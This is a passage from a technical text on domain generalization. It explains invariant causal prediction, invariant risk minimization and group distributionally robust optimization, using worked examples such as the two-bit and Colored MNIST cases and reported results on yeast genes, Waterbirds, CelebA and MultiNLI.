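The guarantee does not cover causes that the method misses. With only one domain, the empty subset passes the invariance test, so the method returns nothing. Adding domains can enlarge the set of causes it can identify, but never shrink it. In linear Gaussian systems, this set includes all the direct causes if, for example, each input variable has a domain in which an intervention shifts only that variable.

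Suppose now that the noise in Y has variance 1 in two domains, while X1 has variance 10 in domain A and 20 in domain B, and the noise in X2 has variance 1 in A and 4 in B. The four possible regressions give these results:

| Subset | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11 | 21 | no |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
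| X2 | 11/12 | 21/25 | 0.92 | 3.36 | no |
| X1 and X2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4/5 and 1/5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | no |

In the full regression, the weight on X2 is v / (v + w), where v is the variance of the noise in Y and w is the variance of the noise in X2. This weight falls from 1/2 to 1/5 because X2 measures Y less precisely in domain B. Given enough data, the method accepts only the set {X1} and returns X1.

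Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives X1 a weight of 5/7 and X2 a weight of 2/7. Its mean squared error is 0.59 in domain A and 0.84 in domain B, while predicting from X1 alone has an error of 1 in both. In a new domain, the pooled regression's error is (25 + 4w) / 49, which is less than 1 as long as w is below 6. At w = 100, its error is 8.7, while the error from X1 alone is still 1.

In the two-bit example, invariant causal prediction returns the empty set. The digit passes the invariance test because the label given the digit has the same distribution in both training domains, while colour alone and both bits together fail. But the empty subset also passes, because the label is positive half the time in both domains, so the intersection of the passing subsets is empty. For the method to return the digit, the domains would have to differ in another way, such as in how often the digit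 bit is positive. In the earlier case of this kind, where both kinds of matching reject the digit, the label is positive in 50% of one domain and 65% of the other, so the empty subset fails and the method returns the digit.

Peters and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One domain was 160 samples of normal yeast. The other came from 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene, using two thirds of the strains at a time and keeping the rest to check the predicted effects. Six of the method's eight predictions (75%) were correct, while random guesses would be correct 9.2% of the time on average. Four other methods got one or two of their top eight right. The success rate depended on the settings, and 9 of 21 predictions were correct with a looser requirement on how well the model fits. This is fairly good evidence that invariance can reveal causes, but the experiment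 did not test predictions in a new domain.

### The cost of testing every subset

With p variables there are 2^p subsets, so searching all of them quickly becomes slow as p grows. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues timed a similar search, which took 0.067 seconds for 6 variables and 1.57 seconds for 10. If each subset took as long as in the 10-variable search, 30 variables would take about 19 days. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017), which extends the method to data ordered in time, has the same problem.

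Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or using a standard method to preselect variables. For the yeast data they did both, with ten candidate causes per gene and subsets of at most three. The guarantee still holds in a slightly weaker form if preselection retains all the direct causes with high probability. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also tried a greedy search that adds or removes one variable at a time. It took 1.21 seconds for 30 variables, but it is not guaranteed to find the right subset.

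There is probably no polynomial-time algorithm that can decide in general whether a non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves this assuming P ≠ NP, and the result holds even if all the non-invariant solutions vary strongly between domains.

### When the noise in the label changes

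The test on residuals assumes that the noise in the label has the same distribution in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues drop this assumption in an example with the same three equations. The variance of X1 and the variance of the noise in Y are both 10 in one domain and both 20 in the other, while the noise in X2 has variance 1 in both. The weight on X2 in the full regression is then 10/11 in one domain and 20/21 in the other. (The paper prints standard deviations in these formulas where the variances belong.)

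The regression on X1 alone has a coefficient of 1 in both domains, and predicting Y by X1 is still the best rule for the worst case. Any rule that puts weight on X2 can have an arbitrarily large error, since an intervention may set X2 to any value. But the residual variance of the causal rule is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so the test rejects the subset {X1}. With unlimited data, the test also rejects the other three subsets, and the method finds no causes.

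Limited data can lead to a worse result. The regression on X2 alone has coefficients of 20/21 and 40/41 and residual variances of 0.95 and 0.98. With 200 examples per domain, a test would easily detect the change in variance from 10 to 20 but usually miss these small differences. The method would then probably return X2, the one variable it should leave out. The guarantee does not apply here because its assumption about the noise is false.

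For cases where the equation for the label changes in only a few domains, Peters and colleagues discuss accepting a subset of features if it is invariant across all the other domains. This does not help with two domains, because excluding one leaves a single domain, across which any subset is trivially invariant. It is more useful to require only that the average label given the features stays the same across domains, even if the noise around it changes. The causal rule in the example meets this weaker condition, which invariant risk minimization (2019) uses.

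### Choosing variables for prediction

Returning only the variables common to all accepted subsets helps avoid naming false causes, but it can be a poor way to choose a predictor's inputs. If all training domains are identical, for example, it leaves no inputs. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the accepted subset with the lowest error on validation data from the training domains. In the two-bit example, this rule selects the digit over the empty subset.

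They also prove that such a choice can be optimal if the label given the variables in a subset S has the same distribution in all training domains and in the test domain. Predicting the average label given S then has the lowest possible worst-case squared error over all test domains that satisfy this condition, because for any such domain there is another in which the remaining variables are pure noise and cannot improve the prediction.

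The condition on the test domain is a strong assumption, and the training data cannot confirm it. Suppose the noise in X2 has variance 1 in both domains of the first worked example. The subset {X1, X2} now passes the test, with weights of ½ and ½, and has an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for X1 alone. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' rule therefore selects both variables, while invariant causal prediction still returns only X1. Using both variables is worse than using X1 alone if the noise in X2 has variance above 3 in the test domain.

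Always excluding effects of the label can also reduce accuracy. In an example by Jalaldoust and colleagues, the label depends on ten bits and then flips with probability 20%, so any predictor based only on these direct causes has an error of at least 20%. Their more accurate predictor uses an effect that matches the label 90% of the time in every domain.

Using only invariant variables can also be better than pooling on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a linear system in which the strength of the label's influence on one input varies randomly between domains. If the average strength is zero, the invariant predictor's expected error on a new domain is never higher than that of pooling. If the average is not zero, the same is true when the strength varies enough.

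Their simulations support this, since with six variables and more than five training domains, the method did about as well as a regression on the true causes. A more realistic test used yeast data to predict one gene's activity after the deletion of another. Pooling worked well in 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target gene, but made larger errors in 269 problems where the two genes were only strongly correlated. Always predicting the average activity worked well in the second group but made larger errors in the first. DICA, the kernel matching method from 2013, performed about the same as the average in both groups, while the invariant subset gave reasonable predictions in both. On a dataset about schools, however, the invariant subset did no better than pooling, perhaps because the schools did not differ enough.

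### Why these methods fail on pixels

All these methods select among variables that somebody has already defined, such as the activity of a gene, but an image has only pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that causation presumably takes place between the objects in front of the camera rather than between pixels, so no set of pixels is the set of direct causes of the label.

Colored MNIST shows why selecting a subset of the variables doesn't work for images. Each image has a red and a green channel, and the digit appears in one of them. The red channel alone still reveals the colour, because it shows the digit if the digit is red and is blank if it is green. Using both channels also reveals the colour. Adding the channels would remove the colour and keep the digit, but the sum is a new feature, not one of the given variables. There are also too many subsets to search, since even a single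 channel of 28 × 28 pixels has about 10^236. A method for images therefore has to learn features whose relation to the label is invariant, which is what invariant risk minimization attempts.

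## Invariant risk minimization, 2019

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a method for learning a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Grass does not meet this condition if it is stronger evidence for a cow in one country than in another, because the best classifier then depends on the country.

### The optimization problem

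Let Φ be the representation, w the classifier, and w∘Φ the predictor that applies Φ and then w. IRM looks for the Φ and w that minimize

Σ over training domains d of R(w∘Φ, d),

subject to the constraint that, in every training domain, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

A representation that discards everything satisfies the constraint, so IRM also minimizes the sum of the risks, which selects the most accurate predictor among those that meet the constraint. This two-level problem is hard because every change to Φ changes the best classifier in each domain, so checking the constraint means solving another optimization problem per domain.

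For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint has a simple statistical meaning. The best output for a feature value h is the expected label among examples with that value. One classifier can therefore be optimal everywhere exactly when

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in all training domains

for every value h that the domains share. The last condition leaves a loophole. If each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark on the images, a representation can keep the mark, so that no two hospitals share any feature values. It then satisfies the constraint whatever else it contains.

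The two-bit example has only four possible inputs, so a representation is a choice of which inputs to merge. Three of the 15 possible choices satisfy the constraint in the domains with β = 0.1 and 0.2. Keeping only the digit bit gives an expected label of 0.5 or −0.5 in both domains. Keeping only whether the two bits agree gives an expected label of 0, and so does merging all four inputs. Of the three, only the digit bit allows useful predictions, so IRM selects it. Keeping only the colour bit violates the constraint because the expected label for a positive colour bit is 0.8 in one domain and 0.6 in the other.

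IRM also keeps the digit when only the frequency of positive digit bits differs between domains, whereas both kinds of distribution matching discard it. When the label causes the digit and label frequencies differ between domains, IRM discards the digit, while matching distributions within classes keeps it. So IRM suits features that cause the label better than features that the label causes.

Unlike the residual test in invariant causal prediction, IRM's constraint allows label noise to change between domains. IRM also has no significance threshold, so Arjovsky and colleagues expect it to return an approximately invariant solution when the data are only approximately invariant.

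### From a constraint to a penalty

To train a network by gradient descent, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty:

Σ over d of [R(w∘Φ, d) + λ × D(w, Φ, d)],

where D measures how far w is from being optimal in domain d, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the domain's own best classifier. For a linear classifier and squared error, this best classifier w_d solves the normal equations,

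E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w_d = E[Φ(X)Y].

The distance is a bad penalty, as the system of X1, Y and X2 shows. Take the domain in which X1 and the label noise both have variance 10 and the noise in X2 has variance 1. Let the features be X1 and c × X2, and let w be (1, 0), which uses only X1. This w is optimal only at c = 0, where the representation drops X2. At any other c, the best classifier is (1/11, 10/(11c)), where dividing by c undoes the scaling of X2. Its second weight therefore grows without limit as c approaches 0.

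A better penalty leaves out the division and measures by how much w violates the normal equations:

D = ‖E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w − E[Φ(X)Y]‖².

In the example this is 100c², a smooth function with its minimum in the right place.

| c | Squared distance between classifiers | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

Under the distance penalty, gradient descent would increase c and move away from the solution. (The distance levels off at 0.83 for large c, not at zero as Arjovsky and colleagues write.)

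Training can still make the new penalty arbitrarily small without changing the predictor. Multiplying the features by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves every prediction unchanged but multiplies the penalty by γ². Fixing w in advance prevents this rescaling, with no loss of generality because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

The fixed classifier can even be a single number. Suppose the whole predictor is linear, with weight vector v, and the risk is convex. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that v splits into a linear representation and a classifier that is optimal in every domain if and only if

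v · ∇R(v, d) = 0 for every domain d.

This equation means that making v slightly longer or shorter does not reduce the risk in that domain. So it is enough to treat the network's output as Φ, multiply it by w = 1, and check whether another multiplier would be better. For squared error, the violation of the normal equations is then the derivative of the risk with respect to w, up to a constant factor. The derivative exists for other losses too, and this gives the practical version of the method, IRMv1:

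minimize over Φ: Σ over d of [R(Φ, d) + λ × (∂R(w·Φ, d)/∂w at w = 1)²].

If the network has several outputs, the same number multiplies all of them. With cross-entropy, the penalty is zero if the network's overall confidence is right in each training domain. A network that relies on colour is underconfident in the domain where colour predicts the label well and overconfident in the domain where colour predicts it less well.

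IRMv1 is weaker than IRM because its penalty constrains only one number per domain, while the original constraint applies to every feature value. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 has zero penalty even if the average label is not 0. The training loss rules this predictor out, but Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether other non-invariant predictors could satisfy both terms. Kamath and colleagues later found some in variants of the two-bit example.

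### IRMv1 on the two-bit example

With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative for a predictor f is E[f²] − E[fY]. If f is a times the digit bit, the derivative is a² − 0.5a in every domain, which is zero at a = 0 and a = 0.5. If f is b times the colour bit, the derivative is b² − 0.8b in one training domain and b² − 0.6b in the other. Both are zero at b = 0, but the first is otherwise zero only at b = 0.8 and the second only at b = 0.6, so no nonzero multiple of the colour bit makes the derivative zero in both domains.

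A weighted sum of the two bits, a × digit + b × colour, has to satisfy

a² + b² + 0.8ab = 0.5a + 0.8b and a² + b² + 0.6ab = 0.5a + 0.6b.

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves b(a − 1) = 0. If a were 1, b² would have to be −0.5, which is impossible, so b is 0. The only weighted sums without a penalty are half the digit bit and the constant 0, and half the digit bit has the lower loss.

This assumes an infinitely strong penalty. For a finite λ, the best weighted sum still uses some colour:

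| λ | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Average training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.218 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.253 | 0.646 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.330 | 0.439 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.370 | 0.381 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

λ has to be in the thousands because the two training domains are so similar. For the ERM predictor, the derivative is −0.042 in one domain and 0.042 in the other, so the two squares add up to only 0.0036. Switching to half the digit bit raises the summed training loss by 0.314. The ERM predictor therefore has the lower objective of the two until λ reaches about 87.

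The average training loss rises as λ increases. Someone who chose λ to minimize the loss on fresh data from the training domains would always choose 0, which is ERM.

### The linear theorem

An invariant relation in the training domains need not hold in other domains. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does under certain linear assumptions. The label is

Y = γ · Z1 + noise,

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of Z1. The variables Z2 may be related to Z1 and to the noise in any way, and the relation may change between domains. For instance, Z2 may contain effects of the label. The learner sees neither Z1 nor Z2, only d inputs X that are linear mixtures of both, but some linear function of X recovers Z1 exactly.

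Suppose that Φ is a linear representation of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs, and that some linear classifier on top of it is optimal in all training domains. The same predictor is then invariant in every other domain of this kind, provided that the training domains meet two conditions:

1. There are more than d − r + d/r of them.
2. For every nonzero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[X × noise], one for each training domain, span more than d − r dimensions.

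The second condition, which the paper calls linear general position, requires the domains to differ in enough independent ways, so two random halves of one dataset would not meet it.

To prove this, let x be the difference between the learned predictor's weights and the correct ones. The normal equations imply that Φ maps every vector in the second condition to zero. If x is not zero, these vectors span more than d − r dimensions. But Φ has rank r and can map only d − r dimensions to zero, so x must be zero.

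For 20 inputs, the theorem requires 40 domains if the representation has rank 1, 13 if it has rank 10, and two if it has rank 20, so a representation that keeps more information needs fewer domains. Arjovsky and colleagues also show that, given enough domains, the second condition fails only for a set of input statistics with measure zero. However, domains can satisfy the condition and still be so similar that detecting the difference takes a huge amount of data.

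Unlike the guarantee for invariant causal prediction, the theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular interventions, and it allows mixed inputs. However, it requires the representation and classifier to be linear, a limitation that *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also notes. For neural networks, Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each domain's penalty removes one degree of freedom from the solutions, so that enough diverse domains would leave only the invariant one. They could not find a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it nearly always holds.

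The theorem can also ask for more domains than necessary. The system of X1, Y and X2 has two inputs and an invariant predictor of rank 1, so the theorem needs four domains. But suppose that X1 and the label noise both have variance s, with s = 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Weights v1 on X1 and v2 on X2 have no IRMv1 penalty if

s × (v1² + 2v1v2 + 2v2² − v1 − 2v2) + v2² = 0

for both values of s. This forces v2 to be 0 and v1 to be 0 or 1, so two domains are enough to find the causal rule.

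Under squared error, the predictors with zero penalty in one domain generally form an ellipsoid, and those with zero penalty in every domain lie where the ellipsoids intersect. This intersection can have several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the result of gradient descent depends on its starting point.

### The experiments

The paper's first experiment uses a larger version of the same system, with ten variables in place of each of X1 and X2. The size of the noise differs between domains according to a parameter e, which is 0.2, 2 or 5. The eight set-ups combine three choices: whether the noise in the label or in its effects depends on e, whether a hidden variable influences everything, and whether the learner sees the variables themselves or linear mixtures of them. Each domain has 1,000 samples. Arjovsky and colleagues used the domain with e = 5 to choose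 λ.

IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups, with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's in most of them. Invariant causal prediction rejected most variables, so it rarely gave weight to effects but also left out many causes. The comparison with ERM is good evidence that IRMv1 can work in linear systems with few domains. The comparison with invariant causal prediction is less fair because only one of the eight set-ups meets that method's assumptions of constant label noise, no hidden variable and unmixed inputs.

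The second experiment uses Colored MNIST and a small fully connected network, with ten runs per method. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible digit rule | 75 | 75 |

IRM recovers most, but not all, of the accuracy that ERM loses to colour. The model trained on grey images does almost equally well in training and at test, while IRM's accuracy drops by 3.9 points from training to test, so the IRM network probably still uses colour a little. To examine this, Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. For an invariant predictor, the curves for the different domains would coincide. The IRM model's curves were closer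 to this than the ERM model's, but they still differed for extreme outputs. They suggest this is probably because few examples have extreme outputs, which leaves the penalty with little data there. The curves also had shapes that a linear classifier cannot always produce, which suggests that a penalty for nonlinear classifiers might help.

Arjovsky and colleagues do not report how they chose λ for Colored MNIST. Selecting it by accuracy in the training domains would have favoured ERM, which scores 87.4% there against 70.8% for IRM. Holding out a training domain, as in the linear experiment, would leave only one for training, and IRM needs at least two. So they presumably chose a large λ because they knew that colour is unreliable or had looked at the test domain. The 66.9% test accuracy is best treated as evidence that the objective has a good solution that gradient descent can reach, not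 as an estimate of what someone without such knowledge would get.

### When ordinary training may be enough

In a closing discussion, Arjovsky and colleagues ask why ERM works so well in practice if it learns spurious correlations. One answer is that many labels come from people who looked at the input. If annotators everywhere label a given image in nearly the same way, the distribution of the label given the image is stable, and the image is in this sense a cause of the label. (Schölkopf and colleagues instead hold that the writer's intention causes the image of a digit.) Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to be needed more when the label has another source, such as when predicting the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray of the same patient.

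ERM can also find an invariant predictor if some available predictor makes no errors in any domain. Minimizing training error and requiring invariance then lead to the same predictor, although finding it may take data from very many domains. Colored MNIST has label noise, so no predictor is error-free in every domain.

A stable distribution may not be enough if there are few examples relative to the number of inputs. Suppose a label is a million times a combination of its causes, and each of its effects is about a million times larger than the label. Predicting the label from its causes requires weights in the millions, while using its effects requires only tiny ones. Common training methods tend to find the solution with small weights, so the model relies on the effects, even if their size differs tenfold between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that a penalty for non-invariance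 could counteract this tendency.

The penalty can do harm if the model is too simple. If Y = X² and X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that depends on the domain, the only invariant linear predictor without an intercept is 0, although X is the sole cause of Y. For such cases, "Invariant Risk Minimization" proposes using cross-validation to reduce λ, which brings the method close to ERM.

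### Training IRMv1

The penalty contains the square of an average, which makes it awkward to estimate from a small batch of examples. If g is the derivative averaged over a batch of b examples, then

E[g²] = (true derivative)² + (variance of the derivative for one example) / b.

The second term can easily be much larger than the first. For the predictor that outputs half the digit bit, the derivative for a single example is −0.25 when the digit matches the label and 0.75 when it doesn't, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.1875. With batches of 100, the squared batch average would therefore be about 0.0019 on average for this perfectly invariant predictor, as large as the true penalty per domain for the ERM predictor (0.0018). Using the squared average as the penalty would also favour outputs close to 0, where the variance vanishes.

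Arjovsky and colleagues instead draw two independent batches from each domain and multiply the derivative from one batch by the derivative from the other. The expected value of this product is exactly the square of the true derivative. Their example code splits one batch into two halves, which has the same effect. A single estimate is still noisy and can be negative, but the noise averages out.

The timing of the penalty also matters. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the method, raised the penalty weight gradually and found no settings that made training stable. It notes that the original code instead trains at first without the penalty and then jumps to the full weight, and suggests that the important thing is to begin training as ERM. One later adaptation of the code for Colored MNIST keeps the weight at 1 for the first 190 of 501 steps,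 then raises it to about 191,000. After the jump, it divides the whole loss by this weight to keep the gradients at a reasonable size.

The two-bit example suggests why this helps. If a predictor outputs the digit bit multiplied by a, its penalty summed over both training domains is 2a²(a − 0.5)². This is zero at a = 0 and a = 0.5, and peaks at 0.0078 between them. With λ = 10,000, the peak adds 78 to the objective, while the training loss differs by only 0.25 between a = 0 and a = 0.5. A network that starts with outputs near 0 and a full penalty is therefore likely to stay near 0 and learn nothing. The ERM predictor is a better starting point because the penalty keeps falling along a path from it to the predictor that outputs half the digit bit.

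Batch size also affects the results. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note that nearly all work on IRM had copied the original set-up for Colored MNIST, which computes every update from all 50,000 training images. They compared this with batches of 1,000 images for IRMv1 and six related methods, scoring each model by its average accuracy over several test domains. Smaller batches raised IRMv1's average accuracy from 67.13% to 68.33%, and the mean across all seven methods from 67.02% to 68.44%. Techniques designed to improve large-batch training helped less, and the best of them raised the mean to 67.63%.

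Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the randomness of small batches, which helps training escape from poor local minima. The gain is only about one point, but small batches also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the seven methods from 2.5 points to 1.1. A version of IRMv1 that trains the classifier w instead of fixing it at 1 had the lowest accuracy with full batches, 65.39%, but reached 68.37% with small ones. Some of the reported differences between IRM methods may therefore come from the batch size.

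Larger networks bring a more basic problem. If a network fits every training example perfectly, its loss is as low as possible in every domain. No multiplier other than 1 could improve it, so the penalty is zero whichever features the network uses. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) shows theoretically that IRM turns into ERM when the model overfits. In its experiments, IRM methods that worked in the usual settings performed much worse with a slightly larger network or less training data. It proposes computing the penalty from a probability distribution over classifiers instead of a single one. On his web page for the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, last updated in April 2022, Bottou calls making the idea work at scale "a thorny problem" but adds that it is too early to give up.

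The usual test on Colored MNIST can also hide a failure because it has only one test domain. A model that learned to reverse the training correlation between colour and label would beat the best possible digit rule on that domain without being invariant. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing on many domains with different colour correlations and checking that accuracy stays the same across them.

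## Group distributionally robust optimization, from 2019

Invariant risk minimization uses domain labels to identify unreliable features. Sometimes people already suspect that a particular attribute, such as the background of a photograph, is unreliable, and have recorded it for every training image. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses the recorded attribute to divide the images into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. It then minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss, so good results on cows on grass cannot make up for errors on cows on sand.

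### From a set of distributions to the worst group

Distributionally robust optimization starts with a set U of distributions that might occur at test time. The aim is to find the predictor f for which

the maximum of E[loss(f(X), Y)] over all distributions Q in U, with (X, Y) coming from Q,

is as small as possible. This is the worst-case goal of domain generalization, except that someone has to specify U in advance, in a form that allows the maximum to be computed.

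A common choice for U is the set of distributions within some distance of the training distribution. If the distance is small, U leaves out large changes such as the reversal of colour in the two-bit example. If it is large, U includes implausible distributions, such as one made up mostly of mislabelled examples, and the resulting model is too pessimistic.

In group DRO, U contains all mixtures of m known groups:

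Σ over groups g of q_g × P_g, with every q_g at least 0 and all q_g adding up to 1,

where P_g is the distribution of group g. Since no mixture can have a higher loss than its worst group, the objective is to minimize the largest of m group losses. U can include distributions very far from the training data, but they differ from it only in the proportions of the groups.

Work before the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues had used this objective to handle changes in label frequencies and to train language models on text from several sources. The 2019 paper applied it to spurious attributes and to networks large enough to fit all their training data.

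### The algorithm

One way to minimize the largest loss is to find the worst group at every step and train only on that group. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Theirs instead keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes the weights gradually. After choosing starting weights, such as 1/m for every group, it repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the m groups at random, each with the same probability, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
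2. Multiply that group's weight q_g by exp(η_q × loss(f(x), y)), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters θ by −η_θ × q_g × (gradient of the example's loss), where η_θ is a second step size.

In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples. Training time is within 5% of ordinary training's for the same number of passes through the data.

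In the two-bit example, the label and the colour bit form four groups. The ERM predictor's loss (half the squared error, as before) averages 0.065 in the two groups where colour matches the label and 1.087 in the two where it does not. If η_q is 0.01 and each group gets 100 weight updates while this predictor stays fixed, the mismatched groups' share of the weight rises from 50% to about 74%.

The model changes along with the weights. If the mismatched groups kept more than half the weight, the best model would use colour in reverse. The loss in the matching groups would then rise, and so would their weight. The weights balance only at 25% per group, where colour carries no information about the label and the best predictor outputs half the digit bit.

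Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges if the loss is a convex function of the parameters. Suppose that the loss is between 0 and B, its gradient has length at most G, and the parameter vector has length at most R. Average the parameters over all T steps. With suitable step sizes, the worst-group loss of this averaged model exceeds the lowest possible one by an expected amount of at most

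2m × √(10 × (R²G² + B² log m) / T).

With four groups and R, G and B all equal to 1, the bound is about 39/√T, so it takes about 153,000 steps to guarantee an excess of at most 0.1. The theorem covers linear models but not neural networks, for which the evidence for the algorithm is experimental.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

The experiments used three datasets that later papers adopted as standard tests.

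| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Whether a negation word occurs | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land.

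CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers often used words like "never" and "nothing" when writing contradictions, so these words predict the label "contradiction". With three labels and two attribute values, MultiNLI has six groups.

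### Networks that fit all the training data

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned standard pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. When trained to convergence with the usual settings, ERM classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group. Its average test accuracy was also high. On Waterbirds it was 97.3%, but worst-group test accuracy was only 60.0%.

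Group DRO gave about the same results because the training loss was already close to zero in every group. The largest group loss is then nearly as low as it can be, whichever features the network uses. For instance, a network could classify most birds by their background and memorize the 56 waterbirds on land. The IRMv1 penalty vanishes for the same reason in a network that fits all the training data.

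Group DRO therefore needs a way to prevent a perfect fit to the training data. One option is strong weight decay, which adds λ times the squared length of the parameter vector to the loss. The usual λ for ResNet-50 is 0.0001, while the paper's experiments used 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another option is early stopping, which for the image datasets meant a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

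| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Strong weight decay | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong weight decay | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

When a network cannot fit all its training examples, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the training examples in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average test accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Stronger weight decay did not help on MultiNLI.

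The gap between 21.3% and 84.6% is larger than the gain a user would see, because strong weight decay makes ERM much worse on Waterbirds. Group DRO with early stopping still improves on the best ERM result in the table for each dataset, by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. A simpler method, sampling every group equally often, came close to group DRO on both image datasets but did worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

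### Adjusting for group size

Even with strong weight decay, small groups overfit more than large ones. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried minimizing the maximum over groups of

training loss of group g + C / √n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to be tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group with 3,600. In the algorithm, only the weight update changes, since the added term does not depend on the model's parameters.

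The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds, where it lowered average accuracy somewhat, and by 1.1 points on CelebA. On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best on validation data, while C = 4 favoured the small groups so much that larger ones did worse. The adjustment would have no effect on ERM, because it would add a constant to the average loss.

### How the choice of groups decides the outcome

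In the two-bit example, someone who has only domain labels might use the two training domains as groups. Following colour then gives errors of 10% and 20%, while following the digit gives 25% in both. Group DRO selects colour because its worst error is lower. If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and colour, following colour is wrong on every example in two groups, while following the digit is wrong on 25% of the examples in each of the four, so group DRO selects the digit.

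The next table shows the corresponding losses when the predictor can use both bits.

| Predictor | Worst training domain | Worst of the four groups | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.269 | 1.087 | 0.985 |
| Group DRO, training domains as groups | 0.264 | 0.916 | 0.834 |
| Group DRO, label-colour groups | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With domains as groups, group DRO ends up putting all the weight on the domain with β = 0.2, where colour is less reliable and the loss is higher. It therefore learns the same predictor as ERM on that domain alone. This predictor relies on colour slightly less than the one from ordinary ERM, but the sign of its output still matches the colour bit for every input, so it is wrong on 90% of the test examples.

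The reason is that any mixture of the two training domains has a β between 0.1 and 0.2, so U contains nothing like the test domain. Mixtures of the four groups, however, include every β from 0 to 1, because β is the mismatched groups' share of the mixture.

### Robust training as reweighted ERM

Arjovsky and colleagues make a more general argument against robust training over domains. They consider the objective

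minimize over f: the maximum over training domains d of R(f, d) − r_d,

where r_d is a fixed baseline for each domain. Baselines can stop a domain with very noisy labels from dominating the maximum. With all baselines at zero, this is group DRO with the domains as groups.

Their proposition is that, under standard regularity conditions, there are weights λ_d ≥ 0 for which the solution is a stationary point of

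Σ over training domains d of λ_d × R(f, d).

The problem is equivalent to choosing f and a number M to minimize M, subject to R(f, d) − r_d ≤ M in every domain. At the solution, each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier λ_d, and the gradients ∇R(f, d), weighted by λ_d, sum to zero. The baselines r_d are constants, so they drop out of the gradient and affect only which weights λ_d result.

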